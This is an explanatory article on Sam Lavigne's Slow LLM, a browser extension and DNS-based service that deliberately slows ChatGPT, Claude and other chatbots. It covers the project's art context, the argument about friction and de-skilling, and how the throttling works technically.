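# Slow LLM: Sam Lavigne's browser extension that makes AI chatbots slower

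## What is Slow LLM, and what did Sam Lavigne release?

Slow LLM is free software that makes AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer very slowly. Sam Lavigne, an artist who teaches at Parsons School of Design in New York, released it in March 2026 as an extension for a single web browser and as a service that can slow chatbots for everyone on a home, school or office network. He advertises it, partly as a joke, to people who worry that chatbots are eroding their skills or their sanity. The worries are real, and researchers have begun to study them.

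### The chatbots it slows

A chatbot is a service, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, through which a person converses with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that has been trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. It estimates which token should come next given everything written so far, adds one, and repeats the process on the longer text. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. VSC's *Large Language Models Without HPC?* (2025), a set of slides from the Flemish supercomputing centre, illustrates the procedure with the example of a cat that sat on a mat. Because the model produces an answer one token at a time, chatbots usually display the text as it is produced, and users have come to expect the first words within a second or two.

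A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that a person adds to a browser like Chrome or Firefox and that can change how particular websites look or behave. Because extensions run on the user's own machine, Lavigne could alter what ChatGPT and Claude users see without the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that make those chatbots.

There were already many such customers when Slow LLM came out. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million individual subscribers. By early December the company was telling reporters that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026)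 that about 200 million of the weekly users had arrived in two months of the autumn. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans use ChatGPT more often over time, and for a broader range of tasks. OpenAI presents this as good news, while Lavigne would presumably see it as the problem. But frequent use does not establish dependence, since many people who use a calculator every day can still add.

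### Two versions

On the project's website, *SLOW LLM*, Lavigne says the extension makes LLMs "appear to run very slowly". The model still runs at its normal speed in OpenAI's or Anthropic's data centre, but the extension delays the answer in the browser by altering the function that web pages use to request data. It affects ChatGPT and Claude, and only in browsers where it is installed.

The other version is called "Enterprise Edition", a name usually given to expensive software for corporate IT departments, though Lavigne gives its code away. It relies on DNS, the system that translates a name such as claude.ai into a server's numerical address. Whoever controls a home or office router can point it at Lavigne's DNS server, which slows the chatbots' answers for everyone on that network. Those users don't have to install anything and may not know why the answers are slow. The Enterprise Edition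 slows Gemini and Grok as well as ChatGPT and Claude. Neither version covers Meta AI, which The News in Data lists as a competitor to those four.

Lavigne warned about the network version in 404 Media's *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, the interview that introduced the project to the public. He said that using a random person's DNS server is generally a bad idea for security, and he recommends that people run their own server with the code he has published on the code-sharing site GitHub.

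Lavigne (2026) offers version 1.0 of the extension on *SLOW LLM*, its page on Mozilla's Firefox add-on site, in the category "Games & Entertainment". It was last updated on 13 March 2026 and takes up 13.11 kilobytes. The extension requires access to the user's data on chatgpt.com and claude.ai, and Lavigne declares that it needs no data collection.

An extension that can delay a conversation on a website can generally also read it, so anyone who installs Slow LLM is trusting the declaration, which Mozilla presents as the developer's own statement. Lavigne released the extension under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone read the code, change it and pass it on, as long as they keep the same terms. The program is small enough that a programmer who had doubts could check the code. Its narrow permissions also prevent it from accessing a user's email or bank.

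### When it came out

The earliest recorded date comes from the Mozilla listing, which shows that the Firefox version was online by 13 March 2026. Lavigne may have released the Chrome version before or after that date.

The Chrome version was available by 23 March 2026, but its exact release date remains uncertain. AgentLab (2026), a site that summarises articles, dates the 404 Media story to that day, which fits the later coverage. ForkLog's *Chrome Extension Developed to Slow Down Chatbot Responses* (2026), which links to the 404 Media interview, went online on the afternoon of 24 March, and Reid (2026), in *An artist built a tool that makes ChatGPT run painfully slow*, drew on the same interview a day later. All of them describe a Chrome extension that readers could already install, and none mentions Firefox.

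The 404 Media interview is the best source for Lavigne's views, because later stories add little and do not always reproduce Lavigne's words accurately. Lavigne told 404 Media that people faced with a slow chatbot might "just rage-quit LLMs". ForkLog reported that they might drop out of graduate school in anger, presumably confusing LLMs with the LL.M., a law degree.

### Who Sam Lavigne is

Lavigne is Assistant Professor of Synthetic Media and Algorithmic Justice at Parsons. Synthetic media are images, sound and text that software generates. He came to New York from the University of Texas at Austin, where he was an assistant professor in the Department of Design in May 2023, according to UT Austin's *Sam Lavigne* (2023).

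In *About*, Lavigne lists surveillance, the police, automation and natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) among the subjects of his art. He also lists programs he has written, including one that automatically edits video clips into montages. He told 404 Media that he had used Claude to help write some of Slow LLM's code, until the code began to work and slowed Claude down. He then had to finish it himself.

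Lavigne told 404 Media that the idea came from seeing how deeply some of his students and acquaintances relied on such tools for basic tasks. He was teaching at the time. His faculty page at The New School, the university to which Parsons belongs, lists a course called Major Studio 2 for spring 2026. Teachers see a lot of student work and are well placed to notice when it changes, but their impressions can't distinguish students who have lost an ability from those who still have it and can't be bothered to use it, and the two would call for different responses.

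### An advertisement for a remedy

The website's short text is written like a medicine commercial. It asks whether visitors are concerned that they or their loved ones are "participating in a massive de-skilling event", "experiencing LLM-induced psychosis" or "outsourcing cognitive and emotional functions to autocomplete". It then tells them to install Slow LLM today, on their own computer or a loved one's.

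Much of the comedy comes from the mismatch between ailment and cure. Lavigne responds to madness and a collapse of human ability with 13 kilobytes of code that make a website lag. A real commercial would then say what the medicine does for the patient, but Lavigne does not promise that a slower chatbot will restore a skill or quiet a delusion. Visitors infer that it will help because people who list symptoms and then name a product normally mean that the product treats them. He has therefore made no false promise about the software, but someone who installs it for a relative they are worried about is still acting on his suggestion.

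The complaints also differ in kind. A "de-skilling event" sounds like an extinction event, which happens to a whole population, while psychosis is a clinical condition that affects individuals. Outsourcing thought and feeling to autocomplete is more a mocking description of using a chatbot than an ailment.

The insult "autocomplete" refers to the phone feature that suggests the next word. It has some basis in fact, because an LLM produces its answers by predicting what comes next, but it understates what good prediction requires. The VSC slides give the example of a sentence about going to the zoo to see lions and something else. To prefer "zebras" to "spoon", a model must have learned something about zoos, and the same training also teaches it grammar and a great deal about the world. Lavigne's argument doesn't depend on the insult. People who hand every letter to a ghostwriter miss the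 practice however good the ghostwriter is, and a better one gives them less reason to go back to writing their own.

In the interview, Lavigne argues seriously for part of this list. He says people are forgetting basic things they had learned to do because they are outsourcing cognitive and emotional functions. He expects what the website calls the "de-skilling event" to get worse as reliance on chatbots grows, because difficulty is part of learning and a tool that removes the difficulty also removes the learning.

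Lavigne makes no such argument about psychosis in the 404 Media article, where the word appears only in the reporter's quotation from the website. The article's opening lists "sanity" among the things people hand over to chatbots, but that is the reporter's phrase. A published interview includes only some of what a person said, and Lavigne may well take the danger seriously. But judging by his own words, he is prepared to defend the claim about de-skilling, and psychosis may be included mainly because a mock commercial needs a frightening symptom.

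De-skilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because a tool does the work. LLM-induced psychosis is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Lavigne's website lists them together, but they differ in how many people they could affect and how severe the harm would be, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

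Researchers can test the de-skilling claim by having one group practise a task with a chatbot and another group practise without one, then comparing how both groups perform without it. If Lavigne is right, the group that had help should do worse, and the more its members relied on the chatbot, the worse they should do. The claim about psychosis is harder to test because psychosis is uncommon and researchers could not ethically try to cause it. People who are already becoming ill may also turn to chatbots more often, so finding heavy use and delusions in the same patient does not show which came first.

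The commercial also implies that waiting helps. Researchers could test this too, by slowing the chatbot for a random group of users and watching what they do. These users might do the work themselves, as Lavigne hopes, put up with the delay, or go elsewhere, like the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Not ready to QuitGPT?*, who tried the extension and ended up back on Google.

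## Why would an artist make a chatbot worse?

Lavigne's reasons start with friction, the designers' word for any delay or effort between a person and what they want to do with a tool. Software companies generally treat it as a defect. Lavigne told 404 Media that chatbots are removing friction, "so let's add some friction back in". By then he had spent about ten years making software that works badly on purpose, mostly to help people do less work. Slow LLM uses the same method for a different purpose, since someone who gives up on a slow chatbot may have to do more work.

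### The argument about friction

Lavigne made his case in conversation and did not set it out step by step. It seems to run as follows:

1. People hand chatbots tasks that they used to do themselves, including basic ones.
2. The chatbot removes the difficulty of those tasks.
3. People learn a skill by working through its difficulties, and they have to keep doing so to retain it.
4. The skills are worth the extra time and effort.
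5. Slowing the chatbot puts the difficulty back.

Conclusion: people who rely on chatbots have good reason to slow them down.

Whether the skills are worth the effort is a value judgement. The other premises are empirical, and Lavigne's evidence that people now hand over basic tasks comes from his students and acquaintances.

Lavigne's argument depends mostly on his premise about learning, which he states very strongly. He told 404 Media that "anything that removes the friction of something that's difficult" stops people learning and also undoes what they had already learned. Taken literally, this is false. A ski lift spares skiers the climb, and they learn to ski faster because they get more runs down the hill. A tool gets in the way of learning when it removes the part of the task that the person is trying to learn. Students still practice writing if a chatbot only formats their bibliography,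 but not if it writes the essay for them. Lavigne only needs the weaker claim that people who let a chatbot do their thinking get less practice and so become worse at thinking.

Lavigne says least about the last premise. Slow LLM makes getting an essay from a chatbot tedious, but it doesn't make the user do the difficult work of deciding what the essay should argue. Someone who waits twenty minutes for a finished essay still hasn't practised writing one. The delay can restore the learning only if it changes what people do. They might lose patience and write the essay themselves, or think about the question while they wait. Lavigne seems to be counting on them losing patience. He could be right that chatbots erode skills even if delay doesn't have that effect.

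According to 404 Media, he also believes that overcoming difficulty is part of what makes creative work worthwhile. A person could believe this even if chatbots didn't damage anyone's abilities, just as people climb mountains that have a cable car. This is a reason to do one's own writing, but it hardly applies to filling in a form.

### Ten years of software that works badly

Slow Hot Computer (2016) is a website that makes a visitor's computer run slowly and heat up. The page downloads an image file repeatedly until the machine nearly stops, according to AMRO's *Slow Hot Computer*, the wall text for a May 2026 showing at Art Meets Radical Openness (AMRO), a festival in Linz, Austria. Lavigne made sure the computer would not crash, so an employee who opens the page at the office can keep working, very slowly. Managers call such behavior "time theft". Working slowly is less confrontational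 than a strike and so less risky, as Technical.ly explained in an early profile of Lavigne, then a graduate student at New York University.

Lavigne also submitted the page to a free service where strangers test new websites, and got back videos of unsuspecting reviewers trying to use it. He told 404 Media that he had not yet tried Slow LLM on "unwitting subjects" but was thinking about it.

In 2021, when the pandemic had moved many meetings online, Lavigne made Zoom Escaper for a digital artists' residency. It adds noise to the user's audio on a video call. On the project's page, *Zoom Escaper*, he describes the aim as "making your presence unbearable to others". The choices include barking dogs, crying babies, weeping men, construction work and a choppy connection, according to Dazed's *Here's how to sabotage your Zoom calls with fake technical issues, crying*. He had already written a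 program that repeatedly checks a computer for Zoom and deletes it. He told The Verge that the purpose of these programs was "deliberate slowdown, reducing productivity and output, self-sabotage, etc.", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Escape boring Zoom calls*.

Slow Hot Computer and Zoom Escaper both work best when other people mistake sabotage for bad luck. Workers used this trick long before computers. An essay on e-flux, an art publisher's website, describes people who tighten a part slightly too much and then claim not to know how the fault happened, which nobody can disprove. It quotes Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, an organiser for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union, who wrote in 1916 of the "fine thread of deviation". Lavigne also wrote an essay called *Gaslighting Your Boss: Creative Experiments in Digital Sabotage*. Slow LLM can pass for bad luck too, because chatbots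 do sometimes slow down for ordinary reasons and most people on a slowed network would probably blame OpenAI. The e-flux essay adds that sabotage has no inherent politics and that companies can practise it too.

Lavigne made other pieces with Tega Brain, an artist who trained as an environmental engineer. *Sabotage, Implementation, and Expanded Geo-engineering* (Brain, Kirsch and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the pair by two guest editors of the journal Media-N, covers several of them. Brain says there that their interest in the history of worker sabotage grew out of Perfect Sleep (2021), a phone alarm that lets its owner sleep a little longer each day. The increase is one minute a day, according to Science Gallery Melbourne's *Perfect Sleep*, and it continues for three years, until the user reaches what Brain and Lavigne, in *Perfect Sleep*, call "total sleep". Three years of extra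 minutes come to a little over 18 hours, so a person who starts on just under six hours a night would end up asleep around the clock.

Perfect Sleep is also a proposal about the climate. Brain and Lavigne used research that correlates average sleep with national income, and national income with carbon emissions, to model the effect of a whole population sleeping more. These correlations can't show that sleeping more would cut emissions. The artists' broader point is that a society that worked less might also emit less carbon, and that doesn't depend on the app.

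For Cold Call (2023) they asked members of an audience to telephone oil and gas executives and waste their time. A short companion paper, Brain and Lavigne's *Time Theft as Avoided Emissions*, explains how to turn the wasted time into carbon savings. The method assigns each employee a share of the company's emissions in proportion to salary:

employee's emissions = (salary ÷ company's operating costs) × company's total emissions

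Dividing the result by the number of seconds the employee works in a year (6,912,000, for 48 weeks of 40 hours) gives the emissions "avoided" during each second of distraction. Their example is the chief executive of Vistra Energy, an American power company that emitted about 95 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020. The chief executive's salary was $1.25 million and the company's operating costs were $86 million, so the method attributes about 1.4 million tonnes a year to the chief executive, or 199 kilograms per second of work.

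The figure for operating costs looks far too low, at less than a dollar per tonne of carbon dioxide. Vistra could hardly have bought its fuel for that. If costs were higher, the saving per second would be proportionally smaller. A more basic problem, which Brain and Lavigne concede in a footnote, is that a power company would presumably keep running if its chief executive spent a day on the phone. They say they assume "in good faith" that executives' pay reflects what they contribute to production.

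That assumption is a joke, but it makes a serious criticism of how carbon credits are calculated. In Brain and colleagues, Lavigne says forestry companies can earn credits for delaying the felling of trees by a few years, and he and Brain applied similar reasoning to sabotage that shuts a pipeline for a week. He calls some of their mathematics "wishy-washy" but no worse than the industry's own. The two artists like to use a respectable format, such as the technical paper, to present a working version of something absurd. The mock medicine commercial for Slow LLM and the name "Enterprise Edition" follow the same approach. Brain says their work isn't speculative because they always try to build what they propose, even if only "on an extremely small scale".

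### Sabotaging oneself

A nineteenth-century factory worker who jammed a loom damaged the owner's property, but the loom played no part in the worker's life at home. People who work on a laptop often use the same machine to talk to their families. According to AMRO's wall text, slowing the computer to produce "labour inefficiencies" may also produce "social, familial or romantic inefficiencies", so digital sabotage can turn into self-sabotage. Lavigne raised the same difficulty with 404 Media, asking what it means to interrupt productivity if the means of production (the Marxist term for the tools and machines people use to make things) are in our hands and we also run our social lives on them.

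Lavigne argues that sabotage teaches the people who carry it out, because to reduce someone's profit they have to work out how it arises and what they themselves contribute to it. If an employer loses money whenever an employee's computer runs slowly, then the employee's work was earning that money. "Sabotage reveals where value comes from: the worker," he says in HOLO's *Sam Lavigne Commits Creative Self-Sabotage as Political Action* (2021). The AMRO text extends the idea to personal life. On this view, platforms have already shaped and tracked a person's online self and sold it as data, so it deserves to be obstructed. That may justify disrupting social media, but it is less persuasive when the sabotage drops a call to one's mother.

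Lavigne himself connected Slow Hot Computer to Slow LLM in a talk called "Self Sabotage: Slow Hot Computers and Slow LLMs", given at the same festival in Linz on 14 May 2026. AMRO's *Self Sabotage* describes the talk as being about slowness, friction and intentional malfunction as ways to resist "extractive computational systems". *Art Meets Radical Openess festival*, by the accompanying exhibition's curators (Bevilacqua, Forte and colleagues, 2026), places Slow Hot Computer in a tradition that goes back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke their employers' machines in the 1810s. Lavigne's users, however, mostly slow down their own machines.

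The idea fits Slow LLM less well than it fits Slow Hot Computer. An office worker whose computer runs slowly gets a rest at the employer's expense. With a slow chatbot, the employer may still lose output, but the worker gets no rest, because the task remains and the tool no longer saves labour. The slowdown may not hurt the chatbot company, since a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and sends fewer messages costs OpenAI less to serve, at least until the subscription lapses. Users of Slow LLM might learn how much of their work they had been passing to a chatbot, which is worth knowing but has more to do with dependence than profit.

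### Slow technology and a chatbot on an old Macintosh

Designers have their own, less political tradition of deliberate slowness. In 2001 Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström proposed "slow technology", which is designed for reflection rather than efficient performance. People rarely notice the time a good tool takes, and Hallnäs and Redström wanted designers to make that time noticeable so that users would become aware of the tool itself. Sheta's *8bit-GPT* gives the example of a photograph made into a puzzle, which its owner has to assemble before seeing the picture, and stresses that such a design can't simply tell people to reflect.

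Slow LLM shares the aim, but it makes people wait, whereas a puzzle gives them something to do and they know that its slowness is intended. A chatbot that stalls for no apparent reason looks broken, and an irritated user is likely to think about the company's servers before their own habits. People who install the extension on their own browser know why they are waiting, so it may work for them as Hallnäs and Redström hoped. For everyone else, the deniability that Lavigne enjoys so much makes reflection less likely.

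Hala Sheta, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, applied slow technology to a chatbot, 8bit-GPT, and asked people what they thought of it. She presented the work in the Creative AI track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Visitors type to Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, through a simulated 1990s Macintosh operating system, which Sheta projects onto the screen of a real Macintosh Plus. They can enter only one line at a time, and the model can use only the last ten exchanges and replies in internet forum slang. If no answer arrives after ten attempts to read it, the screen displays "Robot dozed off..." and the visitor has to try again.

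Sheta also drew on "counterfunctionality", an idea from James Pierce and Eric Paulos, who in 2014 described objects that lack a feature people consider essential. This may be the better label for Slow LLM, which slows the chatbot's answers without changing them.

Fifteen people from the university used 8bit-GPT for five to ten minutes each, filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave a short interview. The average usability score was 57 out of 100. Sheta regards this as a success because she had set out to make the chatbot inconvenient. Most interviewees found the one-line limit frustrating, but a few liked it, and one said it made them "think more" about how to phrase things. Others reflected on how invisible modern technology has become, or whether it makes sense to talk about a program as if it were a person.

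This is only mildly encouraging for Lavigne. Sheta changed the speed, the hardware, the model's personality and the length of the messages together, so nobody can tell how much the slowness contributed. She had no comparison group using a normal chatbot, and people usually reflect a little when an interviewer asks them about an artwork. Sheta says that a larger and more varied sample would be needed. She also didn't check whether the participants used ChatGPT differently the next day.

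One reply also suggests a risk that people may reflect and still reach the wrong conclusion. A participant came away more sceptical, convinced that there are "some things that [AI] just will not be able to reach". But the chatbot was an old model that Sheta had deliberately handicapped, so its failures were poor evidence of what AI in general can do. Someone who doesn't know that Slow LLM is running might similarly decide that Claude has got worse and switch to Gemini.

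An even more extreme case was on the same evening programme as Lavigne's talk in Linz. AMRO's *yorick.chat, introducing the world's first dead chatbot* (2026) announces a chatbot that replies to every message with an ellipsis. The chatbot gives visitors plenty of room to reflect, but unlike Slow LLM, it doesn't take away anything they relied on.

### Individual action, and help from Claude

The browser version of Slow LLM changes the habits of one person at a time, although Lavigne has sharply criticized political projects that focus on personal habits. Looking at climate change "through the lens of individual action is wildly insufficient", he says in Brain and colleagues. Years earlier, he told Technical.ly that he expected nothing from the technology sector and that the internet would improve only through a significant change to "the social or economic model".

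Part of the objection fails because a person who goes back to writing their own letters gets all the benefit of the practice, whereas one person who stops flying barely affects the climate. Individual action could therefore be enough to protect a person's own skills. The pressure to use chatbots is harder to escape alone. A student who gives them up while classmates carry on may get lower marks or spend longer on every assignment, and an employee may miss targets their employer set with chatbots in mind. The network version could ease this pressure by slowing chatbots for everyone in a school or office, but only if the people in charge of the network agreed or somebody set it up without their knowledge.

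Lavigne told 404 Media that he hopes people will think "a little bit more" about how they use chatbots. More broadly, he wants them to think about ways of interrupting "these flows of data, these flows of power". A browser extension might well achieve the first, more modest aim, but it can serve the larger one only as an example for other people to follow. Brain gives roughly this defence of their joint work in Brain and colleagues, describing it as a reminder that people can change the arrangements they live under. This answer will persuade readers who think political change begins with examples more than those who think it begins with laws or unions.

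It also helps explain why Lavigne releases such things as art. Some of his and Brain's projects could become businesses "with a little tweaking", he says in the same interview, but then they would have to sell and grow. A company selling Slow LLM would want customers to keep it running for years, whereas Lavigne can be content if someone installs it, gets frustrated with it for an afternoon and removes it, as long as they noticed how often they reached for the chatbot.

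Lavigne used Claude to write part of the code, which he mentioned without being asked. 404 Media took this as a sign that he is not an absolutist. His use of Claude doesn't refute his argument, and it is consistent with wanting people to question a habit rather than abandon it. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that "anything" which removes friction also removes learning. Lavigne finished the program without Claude, so he had evidently not lost the ability to write code. However, he had been programming for years before ChatGPT existed. Many of his students learned to code, or to write an essay, with a chatbot already open, and his experience can't show whether they could have finished without one.

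## How does Slow LLM slow a chatbot down?

The browser extension holds back text that has already reached the user's computer, while the network version slows the text on its way there. The model runs at its usual speed in both cases. 404 Media outlined both methods in its interview with Lavigne. Browser documentation and how DNS generally works show how a programmer could implement them, though Lavigne's code may differ in the details.

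### How an answer normally reaches the screen

When someone sends ChatGPT a message, the web page calls fetch, a browser function for requesting and receiving data from a server. Fetch sends the message to OpenAI's server, and the model starts writing. The server could send the whole answer at once when it is complete, which is the default for programmers who build on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's developer guide *streaming responses*. Or it could stream the answer, sending it to the browser piece by piece while the model is still writing.

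Streaming makes the wait feel shorter. If a model starts after one second and then writes 60 tokens a second, a 300-token answer (about 225 words) takes six seconds to finish with or without streaming. With streaming, the user can start reading after one second, and the text appears at about 2,700 words a minute, much faster than people read.

Robin Sloan, a novelist who also writes software, thinks this arrangement hides how slow LLMs are. In *Software speed and the chat illusion*, Sloan (2025) points out that an LLM is extremely fast compared with a person typing but extremely slow compared with almost any other computer program. Because a chat window looks like a conversation, people compare the LLM with a human correspondent. Sloan noticed the slowness when he built a program that wasn't a chatbot and needed a complete answer before it could do anything. Even with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which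 was very fast for an LLM at the time, the wait of three or four seconds felt like a serious drawback. Slow LLM makes the slowness noticeable inside the chat window too.

### The extension replaces fetch

JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, allows a script to replace many of the browser's built-in functions with its own. 404 Media calls this a quirk of the language, but programmers rely on it for ordinary jobs such as recording errors. Slow LLM uses it to replace fetch before the chatbot's page needs it. An exchange with the chatbot then goes like this:

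1. The user sends a message and the page calls fetch, which is now the extension's version.
2. The extension's version calls the real fetch, which sends the message to the server unchanged.
3. The model writes its answer and the server streams it at the normal speed.
4. The extension's version passes the answer to the page a little at a time, pausing as it goes.
5. The page displays each piece when it arrives, just as it would on a bad connection.

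Browsers already provide the parts for step 4. *Response*, a page on MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, explains that the body of a response is a "readable stream", which a program can read while the data is still arriving. The page's example fetches an image and copies it chunk by chunk into a second stream. MDN's *Streams API concepts* says that programmers can use the stream that fetch supplies or build their own. A slow version of fetch needs one of each, and if it pauses while copying from the first to the second, the chatbot's answer arrives later but unchanged.

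The following sketch shows the idea. It is illustrative and is not Lavigne's code.

```js
const realFetch = window.fetch;
const pause = ms => new Promise(resolve => setTimeout(resolve, ms));

window.fetch = async (...request) => {
  const response = await realFetch(...request);
  const type = response.headers.get("content-type") || "";
  if (!type.includes("text/event-stream")) return response;

  const reader = response.body.getReader();
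  const slowBody = new ReadableStream({
    async start(controller) {
      while (true) {
        const { done, value } = await reader.read();
        if (done) break;
        for (let i = 0; i < value.length; i += 600) {
          await pause(500);
          controller.enqueue(value.slice(i, i + 600));
        }
      }
      controller.close();
    }
  });
  return new Response(slowBody, response);
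};
```

The sketch saves the real fetch function under another name and then defines a replacement. The replacement slows only responses labeled "text/event-stream", a common label for streamed answers. It cuts each answer into pieces of at most 600 bytes (roughly 600 English letters) and waits half a second before releasing each piece.

The cutting is necessary because more text arrives during each wait. If the extension only waited half a second before passing on the next chunk, the browser might deliver all the accumulated text as one large chunk. The display would then become jerky without falling far behind the model.

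Browsers normally keep an extension's scripts separate from the page's scripts, each with its own copy of functions like fetch. To change the page's copy, an extension has to run part of its code inside the page. This is one reason Slow LLM needs the user's permission to access the two chatbots' websites.

### How long the wait is

Suppose the extension divides the 300-token answer into 100 pieces and releases one every half second:

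total time = start + (pieces × pause) = 1 + (100 × 0.5) = 51 seconds

The same answer would have taken six seconds without the extension. After those six seconds, the whole answer is on the user's computer, but the screen shows only about 30 tokens, or 22 words.

At 51 seconds, the answer would appear at about 270 words a minute, close to the speed at which most adults read silently. A patient user could read along, though anyone who likes to skim would find it slow. With a pause of two seconds, the answer would take 201 seconds and appear at 67 words a minute, the pace of a good typist. The reviewer at Tom's Guide gave no timings but found the extension "extremely frustrating" and wrote that it slows chatbots by more than seconds, so Lavigne probably chose something slower than reading speed.

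The wait grows with the length of the answer. A one-word reply would come half a second late, while a 3,000-token essay, which normally takes 51 seconds, would take more than eight minutes. This partly suits Lavigne's purpose, because someone who asks for an essay is usually handing over more work than someone who asks for a date. But length is only a rough guide to how much thinking a person has handed to the chatbot, and a user who pastes in a fifty-page report and asks for a one-sentence verdict will barely notice the extension.

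The delay itself doesn't save computation or energy. In the example, the model has finished by the sixth second, regardless of what the screen shows. The extension may even waste a little. Normally, a user who sees an answer going wrong can press the stop button while the model is still writing. With the extension running, the model has usually finished by the time the user has read enough to object. The extension can save computation or energy only if people send fewer messages.

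ChatGPT and Claude save conversations to the user's account, so someone who knows what is happening could also open the same conversation on a phone and read the finished answer while the laptop is still displaying the first paragraph.

### The network version sends traffic on a detour

Before a device can reach claude.ai, it has to look up the address on a DNS server. The router normally tells every device on the network which DNS server to use, which is why one changed setting can affect a whole school. DNS only supplies addresses and can't slow an answer by itself, so if the router points to Lavigne's server, the rest probably goes like this:

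1. A phone or laptop sends the name claude.ai to Lavigne's DNS server.
2. The DNS server replies with the address of a proxy, a server placed between a user and a website that passes the traffic on.
3. The device connects to the proxy, and the proxy connects to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's server sends the answer to the proxy, which throttles it: it deliberately limits how fast the data passes through.

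For domain names unrelated to the chatbots, the DNS server only has to return the correct address. Email, news and video can then work at their usual speed, and a speed test would show nothing wrong with the connection.

Many households already use a DNS server to block advertisements. When a device looks up a blocked name, the server typically returns an address that leads nowhere, so the advertisement doesn't load. Slow LLM has to return a working address that leads through the proxy, because it slows chatbots rather than blocking them. *leng*, a free ad-blocking DNS server, has a blocklist of advertising and malware servers and lets its owner add custom records for particular names. It needs only about 50 megabytes of memory, so the DNS half of a self-hosted Slow LLM should run on almost any old computer. The owner would also have to run the proxy.

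Encryption limits what such a proxy can do. Browsers encrypt their traffic with websites and check each site's certificate, a digital proof of identity. To decrypt the traffic without triggering a browser warning, a proxy would need a valid certificate for claude.ai. Since the people on the network install nothing, Lavigne's proxy presumably relays the encrypted data without opening it. Browsers usually send the website's name unencrypted at the start of a connection, so the proxy can forward the rest to the right site. But it could not distinguish an answer from a picture, so it would have to slow everything on the connection equally.

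The delay then depends on the amount of data. The 300 tokens in the example contain only about 1.3 kilobytes (KB) of text, but a server may send each token in a separate message, with labels that the page uses to place it. At 200 bytes a message, the answer comes to 60 KB. If the proxy passes on 1 KB a second, delivery takes 60 seconds. Compression would shorten the delay, because the labels are nearly the same in every message.

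With the proxy, the answer really does arrive slowly. Five seconds after it starts to arrive, the laptop has received 5 KB and the other 55 KB are still on the way, so nothing in the browser can reveal them. The model still finishes on time, because 60 KB is small enough for the machines along the route to store while the proxy passes it on slowly.

A limit of 1 KB a second would also slow the loading of the chat page. The browser has to load the program that runs the page before anyone can type a question, and a single megabyte of it would take almost 17 minutes. Browsers keep files from earlier visits, and some files may come from addresses that Lavigne's server doesn't redirect, but a newcomer might never see the page. The chatbot would then be blocked rather than slowed, and people would soon suspect the network, so Lavigne has good reason to set a higher limit. Phone apps avoid this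 problem because most of the program is already on the phone.

### What each version misses

The network version should slow phone apps as well as browsers, as long as they use the network's DNS server to reach one of the four chatbots it covers. The extension covers much less, but it is harder to avoid in a browser that has it installed, because it acts on the answer after it arrives, whatever route the answer took.

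| How the person reaches the model | Extension alone | Network version alone |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude in a browser with the extension | Slow | Slow |
| ChatGPT or Claude in another browser | Normal | Slow |
| ChatGPT or Claude phone app on the same Wi-Fi | Normal | Slow |
| Phone app on mobile data | Normal | Normal |
| Browser with the extension, through a VPN | Slow | Usually normal |
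| Browser with the extension, using a different DNS server | Slow | Normal |
| Gemini or Grok | Normal | Slow |
| Meta AI and other unlisted services | Normal | Normal |
| A model that runs on the person's own computer | Normal | Normal |

The easiest way to bypass the network version is to switch to mobile data. Students may turn off the school's Wi-Fi by habit whenever something loads slowly. A virtual private network (VPN) normally bypasses the network version too. It sends a device's traffic, usually including DNS queries, through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server, so the queries never reach Lavigne's server.

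Encrypted DNS can have the same effect without the user doing anything. Some browsers can send encrypted queries to their own choice of DNS server instead of the one suggested by the router. Firefox does so by default in some countries, including the United States. The effect comes from the choice of server, since a DNS server on the home network can also use encryption, and *leng* supports it. Two people on the same network could therefore find that Claude is slow in one browser and fast in another, which would help them work out the cause. Devices also store addresses for a while, so the slowdown may begin or end some minutes after someone changes the router's settings.

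Slow LLM's lists of services miss many AI tools. Many companies sell writing assistants and homework helpers that use models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A student's browser contacts the homework company, whose server then contacts OpenAI, so neither version of Slow LLM detects any traffic to a chatbot. Google, where the Tom's Guide reviewer ended up, also puts AI-written summaries above many search results, and these don't come from the Gemini website that the network version slows.

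A model running on the user's own machine doesn't use the network. Blanco (2026), in *WebLLM y transformers.js corriendo dentro de Chrome*, an article on an Argentine hosting company's blog, describes AWFlow, a Chrome extension that runs language models inside the browser and doesn't send the user's page to any server. The models have between one and four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are much weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can summarise a page, but someone using one to escape Slow LLM would notice the difference on harder work.

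The extension could also stop working, because it depends on the chatbots' pages using fetch, and web pages have other ways to receive data. OpenAI's guide for developers mentions one of them, WebSocket, which keeps a single connection open for messages in both directions. If OpenAI delivered answers on the ChatGPT website through a WebSocket, replacing fetch would not slow them. Pages can also run background scripts that have their own copy of fetch, which the extension would have to replace separately. Lavigne would need to update his code after either change, but the network version would keep working because the data would still pass through the proxy.

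### Agents that work unattended

Both versions rely on somebody watching the screen. For several years, most chatbot users generally did, but by 2026 many people were also using AI agents, programs in which an LLM carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and editing files. An agent may work for minutes or hours while its user does something else.

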